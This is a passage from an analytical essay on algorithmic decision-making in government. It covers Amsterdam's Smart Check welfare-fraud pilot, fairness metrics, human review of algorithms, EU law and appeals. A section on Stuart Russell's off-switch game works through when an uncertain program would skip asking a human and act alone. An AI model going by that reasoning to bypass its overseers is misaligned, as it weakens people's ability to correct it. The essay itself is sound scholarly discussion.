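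Przegalinska cites research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found that untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a program for assessing defendants' risk. This finding supports neither the program nor the idea that the task demands rare human wisdom. Przegalinska thinks the right comparison is between a whole organisation with AI and the same organisation without it, and that the evidence is mixed. Software can even help people question their habits by making patterns visible. For example, researchers could trace the care-management program's bias to its target, which would have been much harder with thousands of doctors' unrecorded impressions.

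Her response is effective against the view that AI must make an organisation less rational, but less so against the organisational version of the argument. She regards the care-management case as an argument for choosing better proxies and checking for bias, and she is right that the hospital could have done both. But that does not show that organisations will do so, particularly if they have to pay for the check and lose no money from the mistakes.

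### Which meaning survives

Of the three meanings of "inherent", only the organisational one holds as a general claim about automation. There are two real logical limits: no general rule can cover every case in advance, and no calculation can determine its own purpose. But both apply to statutes, committees and officials as much as to software, so they cannot explain why automation in particular would fail. The technical limits apply to particular systems at particular times, and language models have already removed some of them.

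The organisational claim still holds even if officials have no better judgement than programs, because it requires only that an agency loses some of its ability to notice mistakes when it automates to save money. A program could predict more accurately than the staff it replaced and still do more damage if it repeated one mistake across 40,000 cases, whereas the staff's mistakes were scattered and someone usually caught them.

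The likelihood of this is unknown. Robodebt and MiDAS became famous because they failed, so they cannot show how often such systems fail. A proper count would also include less notorious systems, such as Australia's earlier benefits software and the Dutch student grants program. A fair test would compare agencies that kept their checking staff when they automated with similar agencies that did not. If both groups left as many serious mistakes uncorrected, the staff savings would not explain the failures, and the result would also count against the organisational claim.

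## The argument that such failures are faults of design

Defenders of automation can agree that agencies often automate badly but deny that this is inevitable. On their view, each failure resulted from a choice that somebody could have made differently. The developers of the care-management program could have predicted illness instead of costs. The Australian government could have counted each fortnight's income in that fortnight, and Michigan could have had a person check every finding of fraud. If better choices would have prevented these failures, the failures are faults of design, and the remedy is to design better systems.

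Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Once people know what went wrong, they can nearly always name a choice that would have prevented it. Repairs planned in advance and then tried are a fairer test, and one of the most careful attempts was made in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. They may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home, and more than half the time they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and to find mistakes in a larger share of the applications it did investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it also hoped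 to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The city took nearly every precaution that experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it only 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that can reveal ethnic background. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. One official would check each application that the model flagged, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.

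The city also had to define "fair". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures showing how much the original model's fairness depended on the definition.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
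| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated people without Dutch citizenship worse by every measure except the last, which showed worse treatment of Dutch citizens because flags on them were more often mistaken. The measures give different results because the groups differed in the data. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled in the data as needing investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch.

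Equalising one measure can make another unequal. Suppose a model wrongly flags a quarter of the people in each group who need no investigation. If such people make up a larger share of one group, that group will have more wrong flags as a share of all its members. Any model that wrongly flags people will face this conflict as long as the groups differ in this way. The labels also came from past investigations, so the difference between 60% and 47% may partly reflect officials' prejudices.

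Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden every group equally. Its data scientists did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among those who had not, they did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

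In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Caseworkers had shown the same two biases when the city tested them earlier.

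The pilot's comparison of the model with caseworkers is uncertain. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two methods. If officials looked mainly at applications the model had flagged, as the register suggests, their checks would not show whom caseworkers would have picked on their own.

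Some of the apparent bias could also have been due to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted another year of testing.

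The city probably caused one fault by setting the model's threshold too low, since more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider population. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". An account on openresearch.amsterdam instead calls the pilot's results positive on the chosen measures and attributes the decision to the city council's concerns. The city estimates that it spent about €535,000.

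Smart Check counts against the more confident versions of the design argument, because a careful team corrected a known bias but could not keep it corrected outside the laboratory. However, one short pilot cannot show that another year of work would also have failed. The repair was also meant mainly to stop the system from undermining the city's own promises of fair treatment and fewer investigations. It offered little to the individual, since investigating a woman without cause is no more reasonable when officials do the same to an equal share of men.

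The council of welfare recipients objected on other grounds. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its objection concerned values that had been left out, and making the model more accurate would not have resolved it.

### Has fairness research prevented harm?

Amsterdam's methods came from a decade of research on algorithmic fairness. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that this movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He is a computer scientist and co-wrote the textbook that contains *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, so he is criticising work he helped establish.

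He does count some successes. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased program for screening job applicants, and British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. In his view, companies and governments will usually fix an algorithm when it really is the problem and the public is watching, but he found few such cases.

Hiring software is one of his counterexamples. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video interview program gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf behind her. A program that scored people at random could pass many bias audits, because it would treat every group alike. These audits may therefore distract buyers from the more basic question of whether the software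 predicts job performance at all.

Other disputes have no technical solution. In 2016 reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Researchers can define fairness to require almost any correction, but they cannot calculate how much a retailer should do to make up for a history of segregation. Narayanan thinks that question should be settled through democratic politics.

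Narayanan's verdict on the movement rests on examples, but examples of prevented harms are hard to find because they have no victims. Fairness tests helped persuade Amsterdam to stop its screening after 1,600 applications instead of continuing for years. Research on bias also produced the corrected target for the care-management program. Narayanan is more convincing when he argues that researchers should study the whole institution, since the effect of a score depends on what officials do with it. In Kentucky, for example, a risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black ones, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties used it to relax their bail practices more than judges elsewhere did.

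### Human review

Many governments rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, and Green concludes that most of the research contradicts this.

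Some reviewers defer to the program. London police who checked a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. Other reviewers overrule programs for poor reasons. American judges have often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and have often been harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. Explanations of a program's advice do not reliably help, since in some experiments they increased people's trust in bad advice. A score can also change what a reviewer pays attention to. In simulated cases, judges who saw a risk assessment gave risk more weight relative to other factors.

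Even a perceptive reviewer can make an accurate program worse. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrules 100 of the decisions, 40 of which were mistakes. She would have found only about ten mistakes by picking at random, so she did four times better than chance. But she also reversed 60 correct decisions, so the total number of mistakes rises to 120. If all mistakes matter equally, she helps only when more than half of her reversals are right.

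Later research supports part of Green's case. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. When people alone were better than the AI, however, the combination tended to do better than either. Human review therefore seems to help most when the program is weak, but an agency has little reason to buy a weak program.

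A trial in real bail hearings had a different result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed decisions in which a judge saw a risk assessment for only some defendants, chosen at random. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with it would have made them less accurate.

Green accepts that better procedures could help. For instance, experiments suggest that reviewers do better if they form a preliminary view before they see the program's advice, though this means doing the work that the program was supposed to save. The screeners in Allegheny County corrected some of a program's bias, which shows that review can succeed when staff have their own information.

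Green also objects that human review puts the blame on the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief said that the technology had not failed and blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. Amsterdam met much of the first requirement, but its council members learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and they did not vote on it.

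Human review is better suited to unreasonable treatment than to the other three complaints, because a person can notice a fact that the program ignored. It can also reduce self-defeating mistakes if the reviewer's corrections are good enough. But an official who applies the agency's aim will not restore a value that the aim excludes.

### Machines that are uncertain about their objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the mistake comes earlier, when people give a machine a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, begin uncertain about those preferences, and learn more from people's behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off. Russell and three colleagues set out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

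Suppose a program that schedules home care is considering moving a disabled man's visits from morning to afternoon. It estimates a 70% chance that the change would do 50 points of good and a 30% chance that it would do 80 points of harm. The expected value of making the change is

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 80 = 11

The program could instead ask an official who knows the man. If she approves only good changes, asking is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 points, or 30 after subtracting 5 for her time, so the program should ask. A program that put the probability of a good change at 1 would calculate no benefit from asking and would make the change, even if the change was bad.

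This reasoning assumes that the official judges well. If she is wrong with probability *e*, whether the change is good or bad, asking is worth

0.7 × 50(1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 80*e* − 5 = 30 − 59*e*

That is less than 11 once *e* exceeds about 0.32, so the program would do better to act without her. An uncertain machine defers only to people it estimates to be reliable enough, and Green's evidence suggests that hurried officials may not meet that standard.

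The program must also decide whose preferences count. The man may want morning visits because he cannot get out of bed alone, while the agency prefers cheaper afternoon ones and another claimant needs the morning slot. The program can learn more about what all three want by asking them, but not how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Russell is inclined to count everybody's preferences equally. Many people would agree, but this is the kind of moral premise that Weber thought science could not supply.

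Preferences are also hard to infer from behaviour. A machine that learned from medical spending might infer that Black patients wanted less care, when they had faced more obstacles to getting it. One that learned from appeals in Michigan might classify people who did not appeal as satisfied, although many of the accused had never received a proper notice.

Narayanan raises a further difficulty, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank values in the abstract. They discover how much they value speed over accuracy, for example, only by choosing between particular policies. This supports Russell's idea that the program should learn from people's choices instead of requiring an objective at the start. But if people form their preferences as they choose, the program may influence the preferences it is meant to learn, as the imagined tax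 system did with its annual letters.

Russell's proposal is the only one of these repairs aimed directly at values left out of the objective, and it could also keep a system from defeating its own purpose by pursuing a bad proxy. The case for it is largely theoretical. Developers do train chatbots on people's ratings, but they usually treat the score learned from those ratings as the objective, which makes it another proxy.

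### Explanation and appeal

European law gives people some ways to challenge a decision made by a machine. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Where the law allows such decisions, people can often ask for a person to intervene.

Green points out that the word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many of the most controversial systems, because an official already makes the final decision. An agency may also be able to avoid the rule by having someone approve whatever the program recommends. The Dutch childcare benefits office could probably have argued that the rule did not apply to its risk model, since officials acted on the files the model selected. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about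 the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes wider duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for welfare. Developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act specifically warns about people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It also provides a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions.

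The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Nobody can measure the duties' effect yet, and Narayanan thinks they could produce either real accountability or "compliance theater".

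There is some evidence that older rights can stop a system. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts how a court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private and family life. The government had to stop using it. The ruling protected people who would never have appealed, and it addressed an excluded value, privacy, that individual appeals about wrong results would not have addressed.

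Explanations may help claimants more than officials, because a busy reviewer has little reason to doubt a plausible explanation, while a claimant who has lost her benefit has good reason to look for a mistake in it. But she also needs to see the data and reach someone who can correct any mistake. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined eight consequential programs and found that none seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest its decisions. They think this may be because explaining a complex model and hearing appeals takes staff time that the program was supposed to save. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when mistakes appear, point to small print requiring a person to make the final decision.

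Appeals deal with unreasonable treatment most directly. They can also expose a false saving, but only to the extent that people appeal.

### Deciding not to automate

Wang and colleagues doubt that redesign can fix predictive optimization, a class of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. Their criticism does not cover programs that apply written rules or imitate past decisions. They list seven objections, including poor proxies, changing conditions, people who game the system and the lack of effective appeals. They call these flaws inherent and conclude that institutions should treat predictive optimization as illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise.

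Their most important objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For most policies, the institution needs to know what its action will change, as well as what is likely to happen. Defenders of prediction sometimes compare these decisions to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which only requires knowing whether it will rain.

Suppose a college can counsel 50 students. Its program correctly identifies the 50 most likely to drop out, each with an 80% chance. Many have already decided to leave, so counselling lowers the chance only to 76%, which prevents two departures. Another 50 students have a 40% chance of leaving, which counselling would cut to 20%, preventing ten. The forecast was accurate, but the college used it to counsel the wrong students. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) proposes designing systems around the effects of an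 action instead of isolated predictions. The college would then need to estimate how much counselling changes each student's chances, perhaps by experiment, which takes more work than fitting a model to old records.

Prediction programs can also perform much worse in use than their sellers claim. In 2017 the health technology company Epic released a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed that, given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the program would score the first higher at least 76% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the program by 2021, when an independent study put the figure at 63%. Epic later stopped selling that version.

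Wang and colleagues report evidence that each of their seven objections applies to each of the eight programs. This support is weaker than it sounds because they chose especially consequential programs and selected the objections while studying past controversies. They also count partial evidence, including their own analysis and findings about similar programs. The results show that the objections recur in important cases, not that every predictive system must fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some applications may overcome the problems, and that a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday needs less justification than a court.

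Wang and colleagues also changed the wording of their conclusion, replacing the draft's phrase "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim, in the abstract published in 2024, that such systems "fail on [their] own terms". Someone could accept that the systems defeat their own purposes without sharing the researchers' views on legitimate authority.

Keeping or restoring human decisions can be worse than automating them. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to screening by caseworkers. The city's own tests had found that their screening was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. The city had promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times. Research comparing experts with formulas also gives no reason to assume that officials predict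 better.

Wang and colleagues can answer that institutions have alternatives to both complex models and officials' impressions. On many tasks, a simple formula worked out by hand is almost as accurate as machine learning. An institution can also act without ranking anyone. For example, a court could help defendants get to their hearings, which might prevent more absences than jailing those with the highest predicted risk. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending part of its modelling budget on helping more people, even if it becomes slightly worse at finding the neediest.

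Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. This would keep much of the technology but change what the city does with the results. The program would still use personal data and make mistakes, but a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

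Refusing to automate protects a value such as privacy if the human process intrudes less, and it avoids a loss if the software would have cost more than it saved. But refusing does not by itself help people whom officials treat unreasonably.

### Who would pay for the repairs

The repairs support the design argument best where someone could identify a specific mistaken choice, such as predicting costs instead of illness. They support it less where a repair depends on officials' continuing attention or on agreement about whose interests count. The argument also cannot be tested if its defenders respond to every failed repair by saying that a better one would have worked. To make it useful, they have to name the repair, predict its effect and state what it would require.

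The cost of a repair can lead an agency to reject it even when it works. In the earlier invented example, when only a tenth of the 1,000 wrongly refused people appealed, the agency gained $2.75 million a year and the public lost $500,000. Suppose the agency pays officials $500,000 to check every refusal, and they find 600 of the 1,000 mistakes without making new ones. Including the cost of the check, the public's loss falls to $100,000, a net benefit of $400,000. But the agency's own gain falls to $1.2 million, because it pays for the check and no longer keeps the money it owed to people whose refusals are corrected.

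The agency's failure in this example is a design fault, since a feasible safeguard would prevent most of it. But the agency has a $1.55 million financial incentive not to fix it. Showing that a better design exists will not be enough to get it adopted unless a legislature, court or auditor makes the agency add the safeguard or bear the cost of its mistakes.
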